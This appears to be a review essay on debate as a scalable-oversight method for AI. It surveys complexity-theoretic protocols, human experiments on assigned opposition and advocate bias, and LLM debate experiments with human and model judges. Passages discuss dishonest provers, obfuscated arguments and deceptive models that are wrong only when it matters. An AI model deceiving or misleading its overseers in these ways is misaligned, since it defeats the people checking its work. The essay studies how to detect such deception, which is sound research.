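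Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can hardly tell from the truth. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover, and the extra computing grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so the prover can list only a few at a time. The procedure that constructs the estimator relies on knowing the true answers, so the proof doesn't show whether training can find one.

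### The stability assumption

This protection for the estimator makes things harder for an honest prover. Suppose N is prime, but the estimator gives this a probability of zero. It can again give each range a 90 percent probability of containing no factor and say that exactly one range contains a factor. Each of these probabilities is off by only 0.1, so the estimator avoids the penalty for being completely wrong about N.

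The stability assumption limits how far a dishonest estimator can do this. A way of splitting a claim is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. For the ten ranges, ρ is 10, because one wrong answer changes the conclusion and the error is equally likely to be in any range.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more robust example, in which two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works and the claim is that a majority find this. The same reasoning applies to Li and colleagues' 99 papers. If 66 papers support a claim, overturning the majority takes errors in 17 of them, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 support it, one error is enough, so ρ is 50.

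An honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ρ with each extra round. With d rounds, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal. For five rounds, this is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4, 100,000 when it is 10, and more than 300 million when it is 50.

If the prover can find only unstable ways to split a true claim, it may lose even though both debaters know the claim is true. A false claim loses on average whether or not the split is stable. An obfuscated argument can leave the judge unsure how to treat doubts that nobody can trace to a specific step, and prover-estimator debate resolves this by counting those doubts against the prover. This is cautious, but it makes the protocol a poor fit for mathematical proofs, in which one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checkable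 proofs of mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for the rest.

An early version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. A revision dated July 2026 uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead. The corrected theorem still guarantees only that answering correctly earns the prover the highest average reward over many questions, so a particular debate can reward the wrong side.

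Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case uses this protocol and predates the correction, raise two further problems. Some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, so nobody could give a step-by-step argument for them. More worryingly, there may be compelling step-by-step arguments for false claims. They think cross-examination avoids this second problem but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

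Unlike the two usual kinds of opponent, the estimator doesn't have to deny the claim or keep asking for reasons. When an honest prover is right, the estimator can do no better than agree. The protocol therefore keeps the separate roles and the constant-sum reward, but nobody has to defend an assigned side.

### How much the judge has to read

Human time is scarce, so it also matters how much of a debate the judge must read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

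Suppose a calculation has about a million logical steps, each combining two earlier bits. The proponent writes down the result of every step. The opponent names one step, which takes 20 bits because 2^20 is about a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, the result of that step and the two bits that went into it, for a total of 23 bits, or log₂ s + 3 for a calculation with s steps.

The same trick works on the judge's own calculation. If the judge would normally read a whole debate and compute a verdict, the proponent can write out that computation and the opponent can point to a mistake in it. So for every problem that perfect debaters can settle in polynomial time, the number of queries the judge needs grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't do much better. If every bit of an n-bit question can affect the answer, the judge must read at least log₂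 n bits, and choosing what to read at random saves at most about three bits.

For a question of a million bits, the judge needs at least about 20 queries, and the number certain to be enough depends on how long the judge's own calculation would be. If that calculation has as many steps as the square of the question's length, the judge may need about 43 queries, which is still very few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that such a question would take only about 20 queries however complex the problem, but that figure is the lower limit.

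The judge can read so little because the opponent has to go through the whole record to find the mistake. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and nobody yet knows whether the judge could still read so little if they had less. It is also unknown what happens when the judge is a large language model whose workings the debaters can't take into account.

### Judges who make mistakes

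The results rest on different assumptions about the judge, the debaters and the question.

| Result | Judge | Debaters | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Polynomial time, no errors | Unlimited computing, perfect play | Solvable with polynomial memory |
| Debate with cross-examination | As above, with access to separate copies of the debaters | Unlimited computing, perfect play | Has a checkable proof, possibly of exponential length |
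| Doubly-efficient debate | Asks people about one disputed step and treats their answers as correct | The honest one needs only polynomial time but must predict human answers well | Has a complete argument that people could check, not too sensitive to how raters vary |
| Prover-estimator debate | Treats human judgement as correct in the last round | The estimator has somewhat more computing power than the prover | A true claim needs a stable splitting into subclaims that the prover can answer |
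| Debate query complexity | Reads very few bits, no errors | Unlimited computing, perfect play | As for debate (2018), with slightly more general problems |

None of these judges makes systematic errors, and debate can make such errors more damaging. Suppose a judge is right about every number below a million except 91, which looks prime but is 7 times 13. The proponent claims that there are 78,499 primes and counts 91 as one of them. The honest opponent narrows the dispute to 91, the judge agrees that 91 is prime, and the proponent wins. Although the judge is wrong about only one number in a million, the proponent can choose to lie about that number. As Liu and colleagues observe, exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it. In an ordinary debate, the opponent could ask the judge to multiply 7 by 13.

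In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works if the oracle is wrong about some limited set of questions. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so their safety case requires a limit only on systematic errors, both in human judgements and in any model that imitates them. They acknowledge that nobody knows how low this limit must be.

A majority vote among judges reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If each of three judges independently has a one in five chance of mistaking 91 for a prime, the majority will be wrong only about 10 percent of the time. If they all make the mistake because 91 looks prime, three judges are no better than one.

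The choice of question can help more. To support the false claim that at least 110,000 of the numbers below a million are prime, a proponent would have to list more than 31,000 numbers that aren't, so misjudging one number makes no difference. A judge who had the complete list could check 100 entries at random and would find a false one about 96 percent of the time, without an opponent's help.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) turn this observation into a protocol. They object that debate works only if the debaters have equal abilities and proper incentives, and one of them is truthful. Theorists have known since around 1990 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE if the judge asks random questions. They brought in a second debater because this method needs a calculation fully specified in mathematical terms and fails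 when steps depend on a black box such as human judgement.

Chen and colleagues' protocol needs only one prover for *robust* calculations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. The prover commits to a full list of human answers by sending short checksums of it. It then proves that the calculation gives the claimed result, and the judge compares a few entries with what people actually say. If errors in a fraction ε of the answers don't change the result, the judge needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons in the simplest version. No single-prover method can work for every calculation, because some results depend on every answer being right, and the judge would have to check them all.

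An opponent is most useful when one hidden flaw can overturn an argument's conclusion. But an opponent with limited computing power is also most likely to miss the flaw in these arguments, unless the proponent has to write everything out.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) also has no opponent, but it allows for mistakes by the person checking the claim. The person questions a language model, accepts its claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after one failure. More checks make the person less likely to accept a false claim, but give them more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

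One of their examples is an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. Suppose there are 50 requirements and the organiser wrongly reports a conflict in 1 check out of 100. If a bad schedule violates ten requirements, 12 random checks will expose it more than 95 percent of the time, and a good schedule will pass all 12 about 89 percent of the time. If a bad schedule violates only one, the organiser needs 48 checks to expose it that often, and a good schedule will pass them all only about 62 percent of the time. If an opponent named the violated requirement, the organiser would need only one check.

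## Experiments with people in opposing roles

The theorems about debate assume that the opponent plays well. Experiments can show whether people assigned that role do so, and how often taking a side turns into wanting to win. Psychologists, management researchers and economists have studied this in planning groups, mock trials and logic puzzles. Few of their experiments change one thing at a time, so it takes work to tell whether a benefit came from the objections themselves, from assigning someone to raise them, or from rewarding the winner.

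### Assigned critics in planning groups

Management researchers have two standard ways of assigning opposing roles in a planning group. In devil's advocacy, part of the group recommends a plan and the rest criticise it without proposing another. In dialectical inquiry, the rest argue for a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, so both sides have a burden of proof. In both methods, the whole group must then agree on a recommendation.

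Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both methods with ordinary consensus discussion in groups of business students analysing a company's problems. Both methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups liked working together more and accepted their group's decision more readily.

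Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with what its members had produced alone. Groups with an assigned opposition did significantly better than the average of their members, while consensus groups, whose members discussed freely and tried to agree, did not.

Nobody in these groups was paid for defeating the other half, so the gain did not depend on a reward for winning. It's less clear whether it depended on the role, because the groups with an opposition also had a procedure that made them re-examine their assumptions. A fairer test of the role would give a consensus group the same procedure and the same time for criticism, but ask everyone to criticize, as Bailin and Battersby recommend.

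The basic result has held up fairly well. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 summary of the research found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past research both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry worked better than relying on an unopposed expert. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers and again found that both methods outperformed consensus, so the effect isn't limited to students.

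It is much less clear which method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the opposite of the 1986 study. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, although those groups took longer to produce a plan. The study had only 25 groups, divided between two methods and two types of member, so each combination had about six groups and one or two unusual ones could change the result. Schweiger and Finger (1984) had already found signs that the order of presentation matters, which made them doubt how earlier researchers had set up the two methods.

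In contrast, De Dreu and Weingart's own analysis of research on teams found that teams that disagreed more about their task tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. This may be partly because failing teams have more to argue about. But laboratory groups usually disband after one or two decisions, so experiments with them can't show whether resentment builds up over months of assigned criticism. That possibility is worth taking seriously because the consensus groups in 1986 were more satisfied.

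### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that playing devil's advocate is a poor substitute for sincere disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant was told that two others shared her preference for a low award. A third was presented as agreeing, as sincerely favouring a high award, or as arguing for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted everything the others said, and the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate gave the same arguments. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

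People who had heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view, while sincere dissent made listeners consider a wider range of possibilities. The words were the same, so the difference must have come from what the listeners believed about the speaker.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested the obvious explanation, that people discount arguments from someone who doesn't believe them, by varying what the group knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. In one condition the group knew that the devil's advocate held the assigned position, in another they knew that the devil's advocate rejected it, and in a third they didn't know. The study also assessed the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed, not just their thoughts. The sincere dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates.

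Even a devil's advocate who fully agreed with the assigned case had less effect than someone who held the same view and hadn't been given a role. Listeners apparently respond to the announcement that someone is playing a part, and not only to doubts about that person's sincerity. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with a person who is pretending. This makes sense, because nothing you say can make that person drop the role. Stevens and Cohen's angelic devil's advocate would presumably be less effective too if the group knew about the arrangement.

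Nemeth's results don't contradict Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and still be worse than a sincere dissenter. Her experiments used a fixed script, which kept the arguments equally good. In practice, a devil's advocate may prepare badly, or may argue much better than the one member who sincerely disagrees. The question about compensation also had no correct answer, so the experiments can't show whether participants who thought more widely got closer to the truth.

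Sincere disagreement also helped in a study of employees and managers, rather than students, by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002). It was better than a devil's advocate at stopping groups from looking mainly for information that supported their views. In the same interview, Nemeth adds that a single challenge to a unanimous majority can free people to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong. Part of the benefit, then, comes from breaking unanimity and not from the merits of the objection. However, a group in which everyone agrees has no sincere dissenter, even though it needs one most.

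### One speaker or two at a mock trial

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker began a series of experiments on court procedure in the early 1970s. One of them, published with Allan Lind in 1972, tested the claim that adversarial presentation protects a judge from bias. College students heard about a man who had injured his attacker in a tavern, and had to decide whether he had acted in lawful self-defence. The case consisted of fifty short factual statements, half helping the defendant and half hurting him. In the adversarial version, two people sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read one half aloud. In the other version, one person read both halves.

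Students with no prior expectation reached much the same verdicts whether they heard one speaker or two. Among those the researchers had led to expect guilt, significantly more found the defendant guilty after hearing one speaker than after hearing two. The difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the statements against him. Perhaps seeing a second person waiting to speak reminded them to suspend judgement.

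The experiment can't show that adversarial trials are more accurate. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), the legal scholar Mirjan Damaska pointed out that nobody had established whether the defendant's force was in fact lawful, so the students who followed their bias may have been right. A procedure that makes guilty verdicts rarer will convict fewer innocent people, but it can also acquit more guilty ones.

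Damaska's other objection is that the students never had to find any facts, because they could take all fifty statements as true and only had to decide how the law applied to them. This is closer to hearing two closing speeches than to hearing evidence. The single speaker was also not much like a German or French judge, who questions the witnesses and can follow up on an answer. In both versions of the experiment, the person deciding only listened.

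The result is still informative about the role because little else changed. Nobody answered anyone else's points, and the two readers had nothing to gain. Dividing the same facts between two visible sides was apparently enough to weaken a prejudice. We can't tell from this design whether it would also weaken a well-founded expectation.

### Paying advocates to win

A second experiment looked at the lawyers. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students investigate a similar tavern fight by buying facts with points. Each new fact cost more than the last, and the students believed that their earnings depended partly on the points they had left. Half of them represented one party and would earn more if that party won. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision,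 and the verdict didn't affect their pay. The researchers also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts each student found were favourable.

Advocates bought more facts than neutral investigators only when the evidence was against them. With 25 percent of the facts in their favour, they bought 26 on average, compared with about 20 for the investigators. The difference wasn't statistically significant in the other conditions, though advocates with a strong case bought rather fewer. Both groups averaged about 22 across all the conditions, so paying people to win shifted searching towards the side with the weaker case without changing the total amount.

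This result counts against the economic argument that investigators need a stake in the decision. The neutral students gained nothing from finding a fact and lost points by buying it, yet they bought as many as the advocates did. But this was a short experiment, where most people try to follow the instructions. An investigator with hundreds of cases and nobody watching could behave very differently.

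The advocates then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while the neutral investigators passed on a fair sample of what they had found. Lind and colleagues paired the students' presentations to see what a judge would have received.

| Facts found (party A – party B) | Two neutral investigators | An advocate for A and a neutral investigator | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 | about 50–50 |
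| 25–75 | about 25–75 | about 33–67 | about 36–64 |

Two advocates gave the judge a balanced picture when the evidence was balanced, and otherwise tilted the picture towards the weaker side. Lind and colleagues suggest that this corrects for an investigation that happens to turn up unrepresentative facts. If the full evidence is evenly balanced but the first facts found favour one side, extra work by the other side brings the picture closer to the truth. But the correction always moves towards an even split. If the full evidence is 10–90 and the two advocates have found 25–75 but present it as 36–64, they move the judge further from the truth.

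The judge received about the same number of different facts under every arrangement, an average of 18 to 20. Each average came from only five to ten pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. It also can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of wanting to win, because the students who got a client also got a reason to want that client to win. Objections can't explain the results, since the students worked in separate cubicles and never answered each other.

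### Who knows where to look

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) gave their participants disputes in which one party deserved to win and the other, who deserved to lose, had a piece of damaging information that it would rather hide. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled all the questioning and presentation while a referee listened. In the inquisitorial version, the referee asked the questions and the parties were only witnesses.

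When the damaging fact was entirely private to one party, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. The adversarial procedure did better on both measures when the deserving party had a clue about what the other party was hiding.

Suppose a buyer and a seller are in a dispute over a used car, and the seller knows the car has been in a serious accident. A buyer who suspects nothing has no reason to ask about accidents and may spend the hearing asking about the brakes. A judge who can question the seller freely is more likely to discover the truth. But if the buyer has found a strange invoice from a body shop, the buyer knows what to ask, while a judge who controls all the questions may never ask about it. The opponent is useful here because of what the opponent knows. Without any evidence of the accident, a buyer gets little help from being the opponent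 or wanting to win.

Sometimes neither procedure revealed the fact. Shin's model implies that a referee should then hold silence against the party more likely to have proof. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that real decision makers didn't reason this way. Referees who had watched an adversarial exchange were also more inclined to split the money equally. In a 2004 version of the analysis, the inquisitorial referees were more accurate when the fact stayed hidden, the reverse of what Shin's model predicts.

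Competition can also make experts more honest. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) had two experts with competing interests advise jurors, and the experts told the truth often enough to improve the jurors' decisions. Penalties for lying and the threat of verification improved the decisions further.

### Procedures that people think fair

People clearly like adversarial procedures, but that does not show the procedures are more accurate. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution*, 111 male undergraduates faced an accusation they knew was false. After a trial, they heard a verdict of innocent or guilty. They considered the adversarial procedure fairer and rated its verdicts as more accurate and less biased. But the researchers had fixed the verdicts, so an adversarial trial was no more likely to get the answer right, and the students were treating their liking for the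 procedure as evidence that its verdict was correct.

The preference doesn't seem to come from habit. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that participants invariably prefer adversarial procedures, whatever system their own country uses. The preference matters for public institutions. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues argue in *Procedure* that deciding which procedures are acceptable in a democracy requires considering how the people subject to them see them. But these ratings are not evidence about whether opposing roles help a judge find the truth.

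### What taking a side does to the advocate

People assigned to argue for a side tend to start believing in it quickly. Spamann (2024) assigned law students a side in an oral argument about a legal question and then asked for their honest prediction of the outcome. Their predictions leaned towards the side they had been given. Reminding them that they had been playing an advocate and should now answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference. Men and women were about equally biased and equally confident.

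Eigen and Listokin found the same bias in 2012 among students finishing a moot court competition. Most had spent more than 30 hours on the case, and working that long on one side might have changed their views. The bias can also appear quickly, as Spamann observes, because earlier experiments on factual questions had produced it quickly in students who played the litigants. His own results extend this to legal questions and to people acting only as lawyers.

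In one of those earlier experiments, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of students try to settle a lawsuit over a traffic accident. When the students learned which side they were on before reading the case, 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they read the case first. Much of the harm from being assigned a side seems to come from its effect on how people read the evidence, so it may help to let advocates study a case before telling them which side they will argue.

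Being assigned a side can also bias professionals. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* describes a study in which 118 forensic experts attended two days of training in return for agreeing to do paid consulting later. Those who came back all received the same four offender files, but half believed they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher scores on two scales that courts often use. *The Adversarial Bias*, a 2025 review, argues that playing an adversarial role distorts both how people interpret evidence and what they conclude.

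This partly answers the question the philosophers left open. Govier and Rooney worried that opposing roles lead to hostility, which these experiments don't measure. But the experiments do show that giving someone a role affects more than the arguments they make in public. An advocate who has come to believe the assigned case may look harder for arguments, which helps the judge. But that advocate is also less likely to notice that the other side is right, which makes any arrangement that relies on the loser to concede less reliable.

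### The four-card task

Stevens and Cohen started from Mercier and Sperber's account of biased reasoning. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber try to explain the bias with their argumentative theory, in which reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others and judge whether others' arguments were good enough to accept. Someone trying to persuade others mostly needs reasons for their own side, and can start with a weak argument because they can improve it after someone objects.

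Sperber and Mercier's favourite evidence is a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. In *Reasoning as a social competence*, they note that only about 10 percent of people working alone get it right.

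Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the puzzle to 143 undergraduates. Of those who worked alone, 9 percent solved it, compared with 15 of 20 groups of five or six. Many groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. If 9 percent of people can solve the puzzle, a group of five has only a 38 percent chance of including one of them, and a group of six has a 43 percent chance, so copying from a member who knew the answer would not explain all 15 successes.

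People in the groups disagreed because they had chosen different cards, and they had to give each other reasons. Nobody was assigned to be an opponent, and there was no prize for winning the argument. So the gain seems to have come from the objections themselves. This result supports Mercier and Sperber's claim that people need others to argue with, but not the further claim that somebody should be assigned to disagree.

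*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) shows more directly that people judge an argument differently when they think it is someone else's. Participants solved some reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later they evaluated what they took to be other people's explanations, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. This suggests that a second person is useful partly because the argument isn't theirs, even if they have no special skill or wish to win.

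### Criticisms of the argumentative theory

The most common objection to Mercier and Sperber's theory is that reasoning has uses other than arguing. The psychologist Jonathan Evans titled his commentary in reply to them *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*. People also reason when they plan a journey or wonder what would happen if they changed jobs. The results from groups don't settle why reasoning evolved, because we would also expect them if it evolved to help people find things out together, with persuasion as a means to that. For designing a debate, though, the fact that groups outperform individuals matters more than why the ability evolved.

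People can learn to solve the card puzzle without exchanging arguments, even when they are competing. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced conversation with auctions in which the participants' incentives conflicted. People learned as much as they did in ordinary cooperative groups, and could apply what they had learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to pooled information and to feedback from the payoffs. Discussion groups may not learn in the same way, since they aren't paid or penalised for each answer. The bidders were also competing to make money on a puzzle with a right answer, not to convince a judge, so a false but persuasive argument would have earned them nothing.

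The puzzle also limits what anyone can conclude. It takes a few minutes, and nobody's reputation or salary depends on the answer. Once someone explains why the 7 card matters, the others can check the explanation themselves, so the puzzle is more like the median program than the dispute over property rights and growth. Groups solving it also usually start with members who disagree, so they can't show what happens in a group that already agrees, where Stevens and Cohen thought someone might have to be told to object.

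## Experiments in which AI debaters are assigned opposing sides

People who have to argue for a side soon start to believe in it, and some come to care mostly about winning. Researchers can more easily study the assignment on its own with AI models, by running two copies of the same model, instructing each to defend a different answer, and showing the exchange to a judge. In the experiments below, researchers instruct the debaters to persuade the judge but don't train them on the judge's verdicts. These experiments therefore mostly test the value of assigning someone to object, and provide little evidence about the effect of rewarding that party for winning.

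### Early experiments

The 2018 paper that proposed AI debate included a small test with pictures. Two debaters defended different labels for an image and revealed individual pixels to a judge that could see little else. Elasky and colleagues note that this helped the judge classify images more accurately. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them, so the judge received genuine evidence from both sides.

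In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate on reading comprehension, with people writing the arguments. According to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, one or two turns of debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues then got the better results described earlier, with skilled human debaters and longer exchanges about stories the judge couldn't read. When they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate no longer helped.

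*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) had AI debaters argue about the same kind of story, hidden from the judges. Human judges reached up to 88 percent accuracy, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The second result was encouraging because people had worried that more persuasive debaters would be better at misleading judges.

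### When nothing is hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the experiments to tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. They ran nine tasks with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four models as judges: Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B. Newer models have since replaced all four. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, with nothing hidden from the judge.

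Debate helped most judges when the article was hidden from them, but giving them the article helped every judge more. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 was the only judge that did significantly better on the text-only tasks after a debate than on its own. Gemma 7B did worse, perhaps because it was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse, but it was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no advantage over it. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports similar results for school mathematics problems paired with wrong answers and faulty proofs.

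The link between persuasiveness and accuracy also weakened. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts when the article was hidden, but there was no clear trend when it wasn't. Khan's encouraging result may therefore mostly reflect debaters' skill at finding the right passage to quote. Every debater was still more persuasive when defending the correct answer, which is some evidence of an honest advantage, at least for debaters that haven't been trained to win.

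These debates were all free-form, meaning that the debaters wrote ordinary prose and didn't have to break their arguments into steps that a judge could check. The protocols from complexity theory do require such steps. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of the free-form format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### Controversial claims

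Judges in the story experiments had no reason to favour either answer at the start. As Michael and colleagues acknowledged, their results don't show how debate works on someone who already has a strong opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. They assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. They gave an answer, questioned the AI over three rounds, and answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had access to reference sources.

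Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, who ended at 71 percent after a debate and 56 percent after a consultancy. Sceptics ended at 69 percent after a debate and 64 percent after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

Consultancy did more harm to mainstream judges, whose general views were sound, because they were easier to talk out of a right answer than sceptics were. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, 40 percent of mainstream judges kept their answer, compared with 61 percent of sceptics. Perhaps people who doubt official advice also doubt an AI that quotes studies at them. A debate gave mainstream judges a second source that cited its own studies.

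Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy than consultancy did, although not a good one. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how sure someone was and whether they turned out to be right. A lower score is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Someone who always claimed to be 50 percent sure would score 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after a consultancy.

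### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Rahman and colleagues followed the usual practice of assigning the consultant the wrong answer about half the time, which has a large effect on the comparison. Their counts imply that judges were right in about 84 percent of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and 37 percent when it didn't. If the consultant argued for the truth in a share q of cases, the judges' accuracy would be

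0.84q + 0.37(1 − q).

When q is one half, this gives the reported 60 percent. When q is 0.7, it matches debate's 70 percent, and a consultant that was right 90 percent of the time would bring judges to about 79 percent without an opponent. Debate's figure doesn't depend on q, because both answers always have an advocate. So debate's ten-point lead depends heavily on the experimenters' decision to set q at one half.

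There is still a case for assigning wrong answers to the consultant. A deceptive model wouldn't be wrong at random, and might be right almost always except when it mattered. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* accepts that letting the consultant choose its answer seems more realistic, but thinks oversight research should still test the adversarial case. Both approaches are reasonable because they answer different questions. Deciding whether to add an opponent to a mostly honest assistant requires a realistic q, while preparing for a dishonest model requires knowing how judges do when q is low, which an average over both cases hides.

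Another commenter on the forum post about Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' paper suggested a better test. Researchers could train a consultant to be convincing, add a tiny reward for being wrong, and see whether it stayed honest. If a tiny reward were enough to make it lie, its earlier honesty would have been luck.

Debate's advantage over consultancy also doesn't show that the debaters' replies to each other helped the judge. A debate gives the judge two things that a consultancy lacks, a case for the other answer and a rebuttal. In a one-round debate where both debaters write simultaneously, neither has seen the other's argument, so the judge in effect reads two consultancies side by side. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one, accuracy didn't change significantly. Letting the second debater read the first one's argument before writing also made no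 significant difference, although Glazer and Rubinstein's model gives a reason to expect it to help.

In those experiments, the judge seems to have gained from hearing a case for each answer, like the students in the mock trial who heard two readers instead of one. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which nearly all the benefit comes from the opponent's reply. The reason may only be that untrained models are bad at rebuttal. A model trained to debate might learn to use the later rounds to find the weak point in its opponent's case.

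### Letting one debater choose its side

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tried to avoid the arbitrary choice of q. In *open debate*, one debater defends the answer it would give anyway and the other has to defend the alternative. The researchers reused debates they had already run, selecting those in which a debater's assigned answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly, and treated that debater as having chosen its answer.

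Judges did slightly worse with a debate than with a lone consultant when the model had chosen the correct answer in both cases, and much better when it had chosen the wrong one. These effects roughly cancelled out on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judges, but judges did better overall with the consultant when the article was hidden.

Whether debate improves a judge's overall accuracy depends on how often the consultant chooses the wrong answer. Suppose a judge is right 90 percent of the time when the consultant has chosen correctly and 20 percent when it hasn't, and debate changes these figures to 80 and 50 percent. Debate then improves overall accuracy only if the consultant chooses wrongly more than a quarter of the time.

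But overall accuracy may be the wrong measure if the verdicts are going to train the model. A judge who believes the model's mistakes will reward them, and training will then make them more common. It could be worth losing some accuracy on the model's correct answers to catch more of the wrong ones. The drawback is that the second debater must attack correct answers too, which is why some later protocols let a critic agree with the answer.

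### Judges who start out wrong

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the most informative recent experiment with human judges. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate but did not rise after consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The study collected 507 human judgements across several formats, but the rise in accuracy is based on 92 of them and the consultancy result on 80.

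The design accounts for what judges believed beforehand, which matters because judges who already know an answer can make any protocol look good. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show benefits from a simple protocol, and highlighted a strategy in which evaluators answer for themselves if they know the answer.

One of the ten topics was supersonic aircraft. A judge first chose between two general statements: that humans have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, or that they haven't managed to do it reliably. The judge then chose between two specific statements about the 1970s and said how confident they were. The true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable.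 After reading a debate about the specific statements, the judge chose again.

Carro and colleagues call judges *grounded* if they held the true general belief and *erroneous* if they held the false one, and aimed for equal numbers of each. With a balanced group, the experiment could detect both benefit and harm from debate, but if nearly everyone had begun with the truth, it could have shown hardly any benefit. When there were too many judges of one type, the researchers removed some of their responses at random. The debate group had 47 grounded and 45 erroneous judges. The consultancy group was less even, with 48 and 32, which may be why its judges started ten points higher.

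Random guessing alone does not explain the debate group's improvement from its low starting point of 41 percent. If judges had guessed at random both before and after the debate, the group would have tended to move back towards 50 percent, but right and wrong answers would have changed at about the same rate. Instead, 4 of the 38 judges who started with the right answer abandoned it, while 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong one corrected it.

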